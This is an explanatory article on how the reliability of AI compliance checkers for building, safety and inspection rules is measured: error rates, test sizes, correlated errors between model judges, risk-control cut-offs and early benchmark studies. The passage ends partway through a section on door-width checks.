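# Reliability of AI Checkers in Safety and Compliance Inspection

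## What a compliance checker does and how its errors are counted

A compliance checker is a system that compares a document, image or measurement with a requirement and reports a pass or a failure. Building departments try such systems on construction drawings, and railway and nuclear plant operators apply related software to records of track and ultrasonic scans of metal parts. Early checkers ran rules that programmers wrote by hand. Newer ones use artificial intelligence, often a large language model (a statistical model of text that can also write computer code), to read the drawings, interpret the rules, or both.

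The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's lexicon entry *inspection* defines the term as examining an item and determining whether it conforms with detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, with general ones. The definition is adapted from a 2020 international standard. A minimum width for a parking bay is a detailed requirement, while a demand that exits be "adequate" is a general one. Software handles detailed requirements far better than general ones.

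The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections, introduces requirements for technologies including AI, according to *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026) by CITA, the international association of vehicle inspection bodies. *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, by the British accreditation service UKAS, also lists software validation among the changes. Validating a checker means counting its errors, and the count depends on what the checker was supposed to do.

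### The steps of a check

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule about car parks to show every step software would take to check a building information model, a three-dimensional computer model whose parts carry data such as type, size and storey. The rule requires each parking bay to be at least 2.4 m wide and 4.8 m long.

The software first checks whether the requirement applies. It collects the objects that could be parking bays and exempts any bay on level 1 or above. If the designer gave an object an unrecognised type, the software issues an alert, and the designer must correct the model. The software then extracts each bay's length and width. It refers any bay that measures 10 m or more on either side to a person, because a modelling mistake is more likely than a bay of that size. After these checks, it compares the measurements with 2.4 m and 4.8 m. Each bay receives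 one of five labels: pass, fail, alert, manual check or not applicable.

Checking a bay's width against the rule is trivial once the software has the width, but extracting that width from the design is harder than it looks. The software could read a width that the designer typed in, but that number may be out of date. It could compute the bay's footprint, which fails if the designer drew only painted lines with no enclosed area. It could fit the smallest possible rectangle around the bay, which fails for skewed shapes. When a column juts into the bay, every method that Anand and colleagues compare gives the wrong clear width.

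Exceptions can also arise after the comparison, when someone with authority waives a requirement that the design has plainly failed. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes such a case involving CivCheck, a commercial tool that reads building permit applications. CivCheck flagged one application for lacking a survey of ground levels, which is normally required on sites with steep slopes. City staff consulted their geotechnical colleagues and waived the survey because all the work was inside an existing basement. The flag followed the written requirement, but this project didn't need the survey.

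The last step is the decision. A draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), lists selection and determination under one heading, and review, decision and attestation (the formal statement that an item conforms) under another. This division is useful for AI checkers because a checker can establish facts without the authority to approve. Florida League of Cities' *Buyer's Guide* (2026), a survey of permitting software for local governments, describes current products as flagging a problem and citing the rule, then leaving the decision to a person.

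### Fixed rules and models that judge

AI can be used at any of these steps, and the step determines what kind of mistake to expect. In CivCheck, AI extracts the contents of PDF drawings into structured data, which fixed rules then test. These rules are deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same result, but the result can still be wrong if the data are wrong. If the AI reads a 2.1 m ceiling as 2.7 m, the rule is applied correctly to the wrong number and a violation passes. The advantage of this design is that a reviewer can look up the number and see what went wrong.

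AI can also write the rules. In Anand and colleagues' system, experts explain the logic of a requirement and label example buildings. A language model uses these to write a program, which then runs without the model. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Gao and colleagues (2025) also have a language model write the checking scripts. They divide the work into interpreting the rules, preparing the building model, executing the rules and reporting the results, and treat interpretation as the most complex stage. A mistake in a generated program recurs in every building with the feature that triggers it. This is a problem if nobody tests the program, but correcting the mistake once fixes all later checks.

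A third design gives the model the drawing and the rule and accepts its verdict. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) distinguishes this direct use of language models from using them to translate rules into machine-readable form. A misread dimension, a misunderstood clause and a faulty inference all produce the same wrong verdict, so finding the cause takes more work.

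*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an extreme example from outside construction. Researchers asked the language model GPT-4 to judge plans for rearranging toy blocks, with a rule-based validator as the reference. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is poor evidence about current models, but it still shows why one number is not enough. GPT-4 got 61 of the 100 verdicts right, which sounds mediocre, but it caught only 16% of the invalid plans, which makes it nearly useless as a safeguard. Samani and Atkeson conclude that an evaluator needs two error rates, one for bad items accepted and one for good items rejected.

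### Counting the errors

Suppose a checker performs 1,000 checks, 100 of which involve a violation, meaning a real failure to meet the requirement, whether or not anyone finds it. The checker flags 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant items. The table shows the resulting counts for this setting and for one in which only 10 of the 1,000 checks involve a violation. Fractional counts are averages over many such batches.

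| Measure | Meaning | 100 violations in 1,000 | 10 violations in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of checked items that contain a violation | 10% | 1% |
| Detection rate | Share of violations that the checker flags | 90 of 100 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Missed violations | Violations that the checker passes | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | Compliant items that the checker flags | 45 of 900 (5%) | 49.5 of 990 (5%) |
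| Flags that are real | Violations among all flagged items | 90 of 135 (67%) | 9 of 58.5 (15%) |
| Passes that are wrong | Violations among all passed items | 10 of 865 (1.2%) | 1 of 941.5 (0.1%) |
| Accuracy | Share of all checks that are right | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy of passing everything | The same share for a program that never flags | 90% | 99% |
| Coverage | Share of the requirements an inspector must examine that the checker examines at all | Not visible in these counts | Not visible in these counts |

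Accuracy is a poor measure of a checker in these settings. A program that passes everything finds no violations, yet it is 90% accurate in the first setting and 99% accurate in the second, where the real checker is 95% accurate. Even so, accuracy is the figure that buyers tend to get. Florida League of Cities relays one vendor's report that its reviews of single-family houses are at least 90% accurate. Nothing suggests that this product passes everything, but the figure alone cannot rule that out.

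When violations become rarer, a larger share of the same checker's flags are false. Two-thirds of its flags are correct when there are 100 violations in 1,000 items, but about 85% are false when there are only 10. A trial with extra violations added will therefore make the flags look more trustworthy than they will be in service. The detection rate is safer to carry over because it doesn't depend on how common violations are, but only if the violations in service are about as hard to spot as those in the trial.

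Wrong-pass rates need a similar correction. Most of the difference between a rate of 0.1% and a rate of 1.2% comes from the items, since only 1% of those in the first setting were bad before checking. In both settings, the checker cuts the share of bad items to roughly a ninth.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. The 10 missed violations in the first setting are 1% of all checks, 1.2% of passes and 10% of violations, and a careless reader could take any of these for "the miss rate". The City of Seattle reports 91.7% accuracy, a "false positive rate" of 6.4% and a "false negative rate" of 1.9% for CivCheck. The three add up to 100%, so they are shares of all checks, and 6.4% is not the share of violations that CivCheck missed. Seattle also uses "false positive" for a missed violation, meaning a pass that a reviewer would have sent back for correction, whereas in medicine the term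 means a false alarm. Florida League of Cities repeats Seattle's two headline results, 87% and 92%, as if both were accuracies, but the 87% is a detection rate.

Error rates also depend on whether one counts individual checks or whole applications, and a rate that is low per check can be high per application. Seattle's trial of design rules involved 1,262 checks on 57 applications, about 22 per application. If a checker has a 5% false alarm rate per check and its errors are independent, a fully compliant application with 22 checks has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. A checker with a 90% detection rate has a 73% chance of finding all the violations in an application with three.

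Coverage is easy to forget because a tally of the checks performed doesn't include it. Suppose the 1,000 checks cover half of what an inspector must examine, and the other half contains another 100 violations. The detection rate for the checks performed is still 90%, but the checker finds only 90 of all 200 violations, or 45%. The City of Seattle could not tell what fraction of its codes automated checks could handle, even for simple houses.

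A checker can also miss items within a single rule. Anand and colleagues measure this with union accuracy, which is the number of elements that the checker and the expert label the same, divided by the number that either of them labelled. In their example, an expert labels four parking bays. The checker agrees on three and returns nothing for the fourth, where a column intrudes and the expert recorded a failure. Union accuracy is therefore 75%, whereas a score over only the answered bays would be 100%. A result of "manual check" for the fourth bay would also have counted as a mismatch, but it would have prompted a person to inspect the bay.

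### Four ways to use a checker

How much these errors matter depends on what people do with the output. In the mildest arrangement, the checker only adds findings, and a person still examines every item. The 45 false alarms then create visible extra work, since someone must read and dismiss each one. The 10 missed violations do no harm as long as the person searches as thoroughly as before, but experiments on human attention give reasons to doubt that people do.

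A checker can also serve as a second reader, reviewing items after a person has decided on them. If it misses a violation, the outcome is the same as without it. False alarms make up a larger share of its flags than in the table, because the person has already removed most of the violations. Suppose an inspector has found 80 of the 100 violations, leaving 20 among the 920 items the checker reviews. If the checker still detects 90%, it finds 18 and raises the same 45 false alarms, so 29% of its flags are real, down from 67%. Finding those 18 may well justify reviewing the false alarms. But a checker that tends to miss the same violations as the inspector will find fewer, so independence from the inspector matters more here than raw accuracy.

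Sorting is a bigger step, in which people fully examine the items the checker flags and give the rest a quick look or a spot check. The less attention the passed items get, the more harm missed violations do. If people examine all 135 flagged items and a random tenth of the 865 passed items, they will come across about one of the 10 missed violations. False alarms also do harm, because they fill the queue and delay work on the real problems.

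In unsupervised use, people accept a pass without examining the item, so all 10 missed violations go through. The 45 false alarms mostly create extra work for the applicant who contests them or the official who reviews them. How many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss depends on the consequences of each. No one learns of the misses, which I consider almost as serious as the misses themselves. Unless the organisation keeps sending a sample of passes to a qualified person, it stops producing the evidence it needs to estimate its miss rate.

 

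A miss is less serious when a later inspection can still find it. According to GeekWire's *Seattle to deploy AI to speed up housing and small business permit process*, the city's building department approves more than 53,000 permits a year and makes about 240,000 on-site inspections. If a checker passes a drawing that lacks a smoke alarm, an inspector who walks through the finished house may notice that the alarm is missing. A missing foundation drain is harder to find once the builder has filled in the trench. If a checker misses 10 violations, all 10 remain when nobody rechecks those items, but only 2 remain when a later inspection catches 80% of them. That 80% assumes that the inspector checks the same requirements independently, because one who only compares the house with the approved drawings may approve the same mistakes again.

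### The inspector as an imperfect standard of truth

Calculating the rates in the table requires knowing which 100 checks hide violations. Usually an inspector decides this, and inspectors differ. The best evidence of this comes from restaurants. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial with the health department of Seattle and King County, in which half of the food safety inspectors spent over four months visiting premises in pairs. The two inspectors scored violations separately and then compared notes. They disagreed 60% of the time while observing identical conditions.

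Ho and Elias (2019), in *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*, report that inspectors cited major items of the health code differently in 60% of the joint inspections. An inspection covers many items, so disagreement on any single item must have been rarer. The inspectors differed even when they agreed on the food risks, so at least part of the disagreement was about how to apply the code. Ho also found that peer review led to a 17% to 19% increase in violations detected and scored. Some of that increase may reflect stricter scoring, but the earlier records were probably incomplete.

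The circumstances of a visit also affect what inspectors find. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors schedules could end many violations* (2018) quotes the researcher Toffel on inspectors who work late and seem to rush. Inspectors who had just found more violations than usual at one place tended to look harder at the next. For bridges, *Benchmark for Evaluating Performance in Visual Inspection of Fatigue Cracking* describes inspectors' ability to find defects in the field as unknown and reports 30 hands-on inspections of specimens with known cracks.

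An imperfect standard can make a checker look better than it is. Suppose an inspector finds 80 of 100 violations and raises no false alarms. The checker finds the same 80 but only 10 of the other 20, because violations that are hard for the inspector to find are mostly hard for the checker too. Scored against the inspector, the checker has a detection rate of 100%, but its true rate is 90%. Its 10 extra finds count as false alarms, and the 10 violations that both missed count as correct passes.

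The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* deals with yes-or-no medical tests, which have the same structure as a pass-or-fail compliance check. The FDA separates comparison with a reference standard from comparison with some other method, and the choice determines which performance measures a manufacturer may put on the label. Biswas, a statistician at the agency, sets out measures of agreement for cases where the comparison method is not a true reference standard. By that logic, a checker that matches an inspector 92% of the time has shown 92% agreement, which is a weaker claim than 92% accuracy.

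One way to correct the count is to have a senior inspector re-examine the items on which the checker and inspector disagreed, but this cannot reveal violations that both missed. Statisticians call the practice discrepant resolution, and an appendix to the FDA's guidance discusses its problems. In the example above, the senior inspector would re-examine 55 items and confirm the checker's 10 additional discoveries. The count of known violations would rise to 90, and the checker's measured detection rate would remain 100%, even though it and the first inspector both missed another 10. Detecting such misses requires a new examination of a random sample of the items that both passed, or test items whose true condition the examiner already knows. Such test items are feasible for cracks in steel. Whether a building meets a general requirement such as an adequate exit is a matter of professional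 judgement, so the best available standard is probably a panel of inspectors who judge independently.

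## Calculations: how many tests a low miss rate requires

An examiner can test a checker by running known violations through it and counting how many it flags. A perfect score on a short test is weak evidence of a low miss rate, because a checker that misses one violation in ten will often flag every violation in a short test. The test has to include enough violations to make a perfect score by luck unlikely.

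### The zero-failure test

Suppose a checker misses each violation with probability p. It then detects n violations in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 10%, the checker has a 35% chance of detecting ten out of ten, so a perfect score on ten violations is weak evidence of a low miss rate. For 29 violations, the chance falls to 4.7%. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. After 29 detections out of 29, an examiner can therefore reject every miss rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence.

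Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for n gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to plan tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. For small p, n is about 3/p, so supporting a claim of a p ten times smaller takes about ten times as many tests.

| Miss rate to reject at 95% confidence | Violations needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
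|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

One miss in 299 items raises the highest miss rate that the examiner cannot reject from 1.0% to 1.6%, and two misses raise it to 2.1%. Before the test starts, the examiner has to decide how many misses to allow, because someone who extends the test after every miss until the checker passes will approve bad checkers more than 5% of the time. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad checker is approved. If a supplier submits 20 versions that each miss 1% of violations, about one will pass a 299-item test by luck.

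A good checker can also fail the test. One that misses only 0.5% of violations, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 items without a miss. At a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A supplier who wants to prove a miss rate of no more than 1% therefore needs a checker that is far better than that, or a longer test that allows a few misses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, considers a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit and distinguishes the error of rejecting it from the error of accepting a bad system.

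The numbers in the table are counts of violations, which are harder to collect than items. If 1% of items contain a violation, someone must examine about 29,900 items to collect 299 violations, even if that person overlooks none. Planting violations in clean items takes much less work, but the result then depends on how realistic the planted violations are.

### Whether the test items resemble the real ones

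The formula assumes that test outcomes are independent and that the test violations resemble those the checker will encounter in use. Salako and Zhao (2022) note that software assessors often assume independent, identically distributed trials, partly because this is mathematically convenient. The independence assumption can easily be false for building plans. If a designer copies the same undersized door into 12 apartments, detecting all 12 is closer to one successful test than to 12.

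The violations in a test can vary in difficulty, as long as the mix is the same as in actual use. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues simulated age-estimation software whose errors had a standard deviation of three years, using equal numbers of minors at each age from 12 to 17. In a test with 60 minors, the software caught all of them with a cut-off at an estimated age of 23.4. Given the simulated errors, the miss rate at that cut-off would be 1.6% for 17-year-olds, less than 0.01% for 12-year-olds, and about 0.45% on average. Minors who try to buy alcohol are presumably closer to 17 than to 12. If all of them were 17, the miss rate in the shop would be more than three times the test average.

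*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a partial remedy, sorting the test items into classes and weighting each class by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose a checker misses 2% of wrong dimensions and 20% of faulty escape routes. A test with 80% wrong dimensions and 20% faulty escape routes gives an average miss rate of 5.6%. If the two are equally common in operation, the weighted rate is 11%. Weighting only works when the examiner knows the mix in operation and has enough tests in every class, so it can't correct for a class that the test left out.

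Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that assumptions like these are unwarranted for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. They also point out that a reliability claim applies only to the version tested. If a supplier replaces the language model inside a checker, the count of successful tests restarts at zero unless someone can justify carrying over the old results.

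Littlewood and Strigini (2022) reply in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that failing to sample the dates on which a program will run is a textbook mistake, not a reason to give up statistical evidence. I find this convincing when the examiner knows which conditions matter. A new edition of the building code, for example, is an obvious condition that an examiner can test. But Daniels and Tudor are right that it is hard to list everything in the environment that a program depends on. A drawing office's new export settings could change how a checker reads every plan, and few examiners would think to sample them.

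### How misses accumulate

At a 90% detection rate, the chance of catching every violation in a plan is 73% for three independent violations, as calculated earlier, 59% (0.9^5) for five, and 35% for ten. To have a 95% chance of catching all five, the checker would need a detection rate of about 99%.

The 59% assumes that misses within a plan are independent. At the other extreme, a checker could misread 10% of plans so badly that it misses all five violations in each, and catch every violation in the rest. Its detection rate would still be 90%. Over 1,000 such plans, the two checkers would each miss about 500 violations, but the first would leave at least one violation in roughly 410 plans, while the second would leave all five in 100 plans. The second looks better in a count of clean plans, but a building with all five violations is likely to be more dangerous than one with fewer.

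### What a second check adds

A second check lowers the miss rate only if it catches violations that the first one missed. Suppose the first check misses 10% of violations and the second misses 20%. Out of 100 violations, the first check misses ten. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 20% of those ten, so two violations get through and the joint miss rate is 2%. If the second check misses every violation that the first one missed, all ten get through and the joint miss rate is 10%, the highest it can be.

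Two checks can share misses without sharing any code or training. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) attributes this to the "intrinsic hardness" of inputs. Suppose half of all violations are easy and half are hard. The first check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the second misses 4% and 36%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 20%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss 3.3% of all violations, because a violation the first check misses is more likely to be hard.

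In the classic experiment on this, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, report that the versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and that they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor cite a later analysis of the same data by Hatton, who found that a majority vote among three versions improved reliability by a factor of 5 to 9. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the factor would have been nearly 500. The smaller gain was still useful, but it comes from a single experiment.

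AI checks have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two AI-written answers. Among ten judges built from five small models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By their formula, n judges with average correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, or about 3.5 for these ten. Three leading models from different companies were each more accurate (91% to 93%), but their error correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

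If two checks have miss rates a and b and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a violation with probability ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)). With miss rates of 10% and 20%, the joint miss rate is 4.5% at a correlation of 0.21 and 8.7% at 0.56. These figures are only illustrative, since the correlations come from comparing answers rather than inspecting buildings, but they suggest that a second leading model may add much less than its accuracy implies.

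Researchers disagree on how much a different supplier helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference, with a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 within one company. Both papers and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) find that more capable models share more of their errors. Combining leading models with small ones gave Hossain and colleagues much lower correlations, around 0.07, but this did not guarantee a better verdict. On one dataset, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

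Samani and Atkeson recommend measuring each model's errors against a trusted reference on the same inputs before relying on agreement between models. For a pair of checks, this means counting how many known violations both miss, rather than multiplying their separate miss rates.

### When to examine a pass

A person can also serve as the second check. Let q be the chance that an item the AI checker passed has a violation, H the cost of the harm if the violation remains, d the chance that the person finds it, and C the cost of examining the item. Accepting the pass costs qH on average. Examining the item costs C, plus an average of q(1 − d)H for violations the person misses. Examination costs less when qdH is greater than C.

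In an example with invented figures, suppose q is 1.2%, as in the first setting of the earlier 1,000-check table, a missed violation causes $100,000 of harm, an examination costs $50, and a person finds 80% of hidden violations. Examining a pass then prevents 0.012 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $960 of harm on average, which is 19 times its cost. In the table's other setting, where violations are rarer and only 0.1% of passes are wrong, the benefit is about $85. If a later inspection would catch 80% of the remaining violations anyway, these benefits fall to $192 and $17. Examination is worth its cost in every case except the last.

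The value of d is easy to get wrong because it is the person's detection rate for violations that the checker missed, which may be much lower than their rate for violations in general. If d were 4%, examining a pass in the first setting would prevent only $48 of harm. The cost of the person's own false alarms also belongs in C.

An office can estimate q from the continuing sample of passes described earlier. Samani and Atkeson suggest weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. If an office examines every hospital pass and only one in 20 garage passes, each garage pass it examines counts 20 times.

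Some harms are hard to price. A blocked fire exit might kill people, and the office that saves $50 does not bear the harm. An expected value also treats one $100 million collapse as equivalent to 1,000 repairs at $100,000, although a city could absorb the repairs far more easily. One way around this is to work out what value of H a decision implies. An office that accepts passes unexamined when q is 1.2% and d is 80% is acting as if a violation did less than about $5,200 of harm. Few officials would defend that figure for a fire exit. For requirements like this, I think it is more honest to examine every item than to argue about H.

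### Handing uncertain items to a person

The cost rule treats all passes alike, but some are more doubtful than others. In selective prediction, software decides the items for which its confidence is high and sends the rest to a person. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores possible actions. If exactly one action scores above a calibrated threshold, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks the user. A checker could similarly pass items with low suspicion scores and send the others to an inspector.

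*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for choosing a cut-off that keeps the average loss below a chosen level. To limit missed violations, an examiner collects n known violations that were not used to build the checker and has the checker score them. The examiner starts with the most cautious cut-off and loosens it as long as (misses + 1) / (n + 1) stays at or below the target miss rate. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. With a target of 1%, the checker can miss none of 99 known violations, or at most two of 299.

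This is more lenient than the zero-failure test, which permits no misses in 299, because the guarantee is weaker. The miss rate will be at most 1% on average over repeated draws of the known violations, but it may be higher for any one draw. With 99 known violations and a cut-off just cautious enough to catch all of them, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so some splits must have exceeded 10%.

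The guarantee does not limit how much work is left for people. In the age-estimation simulation, a shop assistant checks anyone whose estimated age is below the cut-off. When the cut-off was set using a test of 60 minors, 82% of adults passed without a check. In the test with 600 minors, one extreme estimate raised the cut-off to 26.9, and only 71% of adults passed without a check. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues caution that choosing a cut-off after the test can make reliability look better than it would with a cut-off fixed in advance. Testing the chosen cut-off on new violations avoids this problem.

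Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, meaning that the known violations and the next one could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new building type or a revised code can break this. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies the method to screening orders for synthetic DNA and tests it by holding out whole biological families of hazards. The researchers measured shifts of 0.19 to 0.44 in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. A shift of 0.19 could, in the worst case, raise a 1% miss rate to 20%. At the targets they tested, this shift mattered more than the number of known hazards, so collecting more hazards of the same kind would not have solved the problem. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to drifting data and sudden changes, and reports that it met the risk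 requirements in simulations of both.

The loss must also never increase as the cut-off becomes more cautious. The number of missed violations meets this condition, but the share of passes that are wrong may not. In the first setting of the 1,000-check table, 10 of 865 passes are wrong, or 1.2%. If a more cautious cut-off sends 400 compliant items but none of the ten violations to a person, 10 of the remaining 465 passes are wrong, or 2.2%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their procedure can fail by almost any amount with losses that break this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers guarantees for such losses and applies them to selective image classification.

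Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average miss rate over all violations. A checker could miss 0.5% of violations in houses and 5.5% in hospitals and still average 1%, if a tenth of the violations are in hospitals and the rest are in houses. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) provides a guarantee for each group, even when groups overlap, but someone has to specify the groups.

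A more basic problem is that confidence scores may not reveal the mistakes. If a checker confidently misreads a dimension, only a very cautious cut-off will send the error to a person, and that cut-off will send most compliant items too. Handing doubtful items to a second AI may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a cheaper kind of AI judge and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the cheaper judges. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

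### The limits of testing

The most demanding safety claims would take too long to confirm by testing. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. The average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would have to run for more than a million years before a failure was likely. Even 10,000 copies running at once would need 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing.

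Combining several imperfect programs does not avoid the problem, because someone must show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

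Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A system that receives one input a day would need 1.32 years of testing instead of a million if each test takes a tenth of a second. Compliance checkers seem to qualify, since software can run through thousands of old plans overnight, but someone also has to know the right answers. If 1% of the items in ordinary plans contain a violation, people would have to examine about 300,000 items to prove a miss rate below 0.1%. At ten minutes each, that is about 50,000 hours of skilled work. If those people mislabel 1% of the violations, a measured miss rate of 0.1% means very little. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make the general point that fast computers make extensive testing practical, but the test equipment and the supposedly correct answers are then open to doubt.

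It can still be possible to support more modest claims. Littlewood and Strigini say in the 2011 article that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although others often attribute one to them. Their 2022 reply cites the main protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, which was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000 because other protections backed it up. Statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. Strigini (2025) observes that an outlandish claim can often be made provable by making it more modest and finding some actual evidence. For a checker, a 1% miss rate backed up by a second inspection is a modest claim of this sort.

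The argument for a claim can be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, include this possibility in the calculation. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a checker's miss rate is at most 0.1%, but thinks it could be as high as 20% if the test was flawed. The upper bound on the chance of missing the next violation is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% doubt, so improving the claim from 0.1% to 0.01% would hardly change the bound.

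Bishop and colleagues show that failure-free service gradually lowers this bound. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. After 1,000 demands without an accident, the assessor can accept a bound of one in 10,000. This works because people notice accidents. A missing fire barrier inside a finished wall can go unnoticed for decades, so years without complaints do little to lower the bound for a checker if nobody examines the work it passes.

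## Laboratory benchmarks: AI models applied to building and safety rules

Researchers compare AI models by testing them on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. For a compliance checker, the items might be building models, drawings or photographs, and the answers show which of them break a rule. A benchmark costs far less than a trial in a permit office, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model is released. But its score is easy to misread, because it depends on which rules and buildings the researchers chose and who decided the right answers.

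### How researchers build a benchmark

*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review* (Alnuzha and Bloch, 2026) tested AI on ten building rules, including a minimum door width and a requirement that bathroom doors open outward. *Assessing the Viability of LLM Agents for Generating Reusable Compliance Checking Functions* (Fuchs, Hellin and Borrmann, 2026) tested it on 16, including rules on the height of stair risers and the clear space in front of doors. A building code contains far more requirements than either study covered. Both teams chose rules with a definite answer, and neither included a general requirement such as one for an "adequate" exit.

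Fuchs and colleagues ran their checks on 12 freely available building models. *An Agentic AI System for Roof Design Compliance* (Nawari and Lawal, 2026) used 15 roof designs from Florida. *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) used 260 photographs from public collections to test the detection of hazards on building sites. Public material lets other people repeat a test, but it may already be in an AI model's training data.

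The four studies also differed in how the correct answers were set. Nawari and Lawal had the best arrangement: a licensed architect and a structural engineer who had not helped develop the system labelled the drawings. Alnuzha and Bloch worked out the answers themselves from the dimensions in their building models. Fuchs and colleagues took theirs from Solibri, a commercial rule-checking program, so their scores measure agreement with Solibri. Orooje and colleagues used two annotators with three and four years of experience in construction safety, who both labelled the same fifth of the test photographs and mostly agreed.

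AI researchers usually report recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of flags that are real). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It treats misses and false alarms alike, which makes it a poor fit for safety. In one of Fuchs and colleagues' tests, a program that checked stair risers found every violation, but only 30% of its flags were real, so its F1 was 0.46. A program that found 30% of the violations and raised no false alarms would also score 0.46, despite missing the other 70%.

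| Study | AI models | Test material | Who set the right answers | Violations to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alnuzha and Bloch | Gemini 3 Pro preview, tested January 2026 | Three building models, six stored rules and four new ones | The researchers | 24 across three of the new rules |
| Fuchs and colleagues | GLM-4.7, published July 2026 | Four unseen building models, 16 rules | Solibri | 263 |
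| Nawari and Lawal | GPT-5.4, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 nano, Mistral Small 3.1, published July 2026 | 15 roof projects, 60 decisions | An architect and a structural engineer | None confirmed, 45 items needing review |
| Orooje and colleagues | GPT-4V and four others, published September 2026 | 260 site photographs | Two annotators | 421 hazards |

GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the table. Companies have released stronger models since, so current systems may make fewer errors than these rates suggest. Better models would not fix the weaknesses in the test designs.

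### Door widths and escape routes

Alnuzha and Bloch built an add-in for Revit, a program architects use to design buildings. A designer types a request in ordinary language. If the request matches a stored rule, the system runs that rule's code. Otherwise, a language model writes new code, and the system keeps it if the designer approves the result.

In the first experiment, the system already had working code for six rules. The researchers worded the request for each rule in five ways, and Gemini 3 Pro picked the right rule all 30 times. This result shows that the model understood the designer's requests, but it isn't evidence that a language model can judge a building, because the stored code did the checking.

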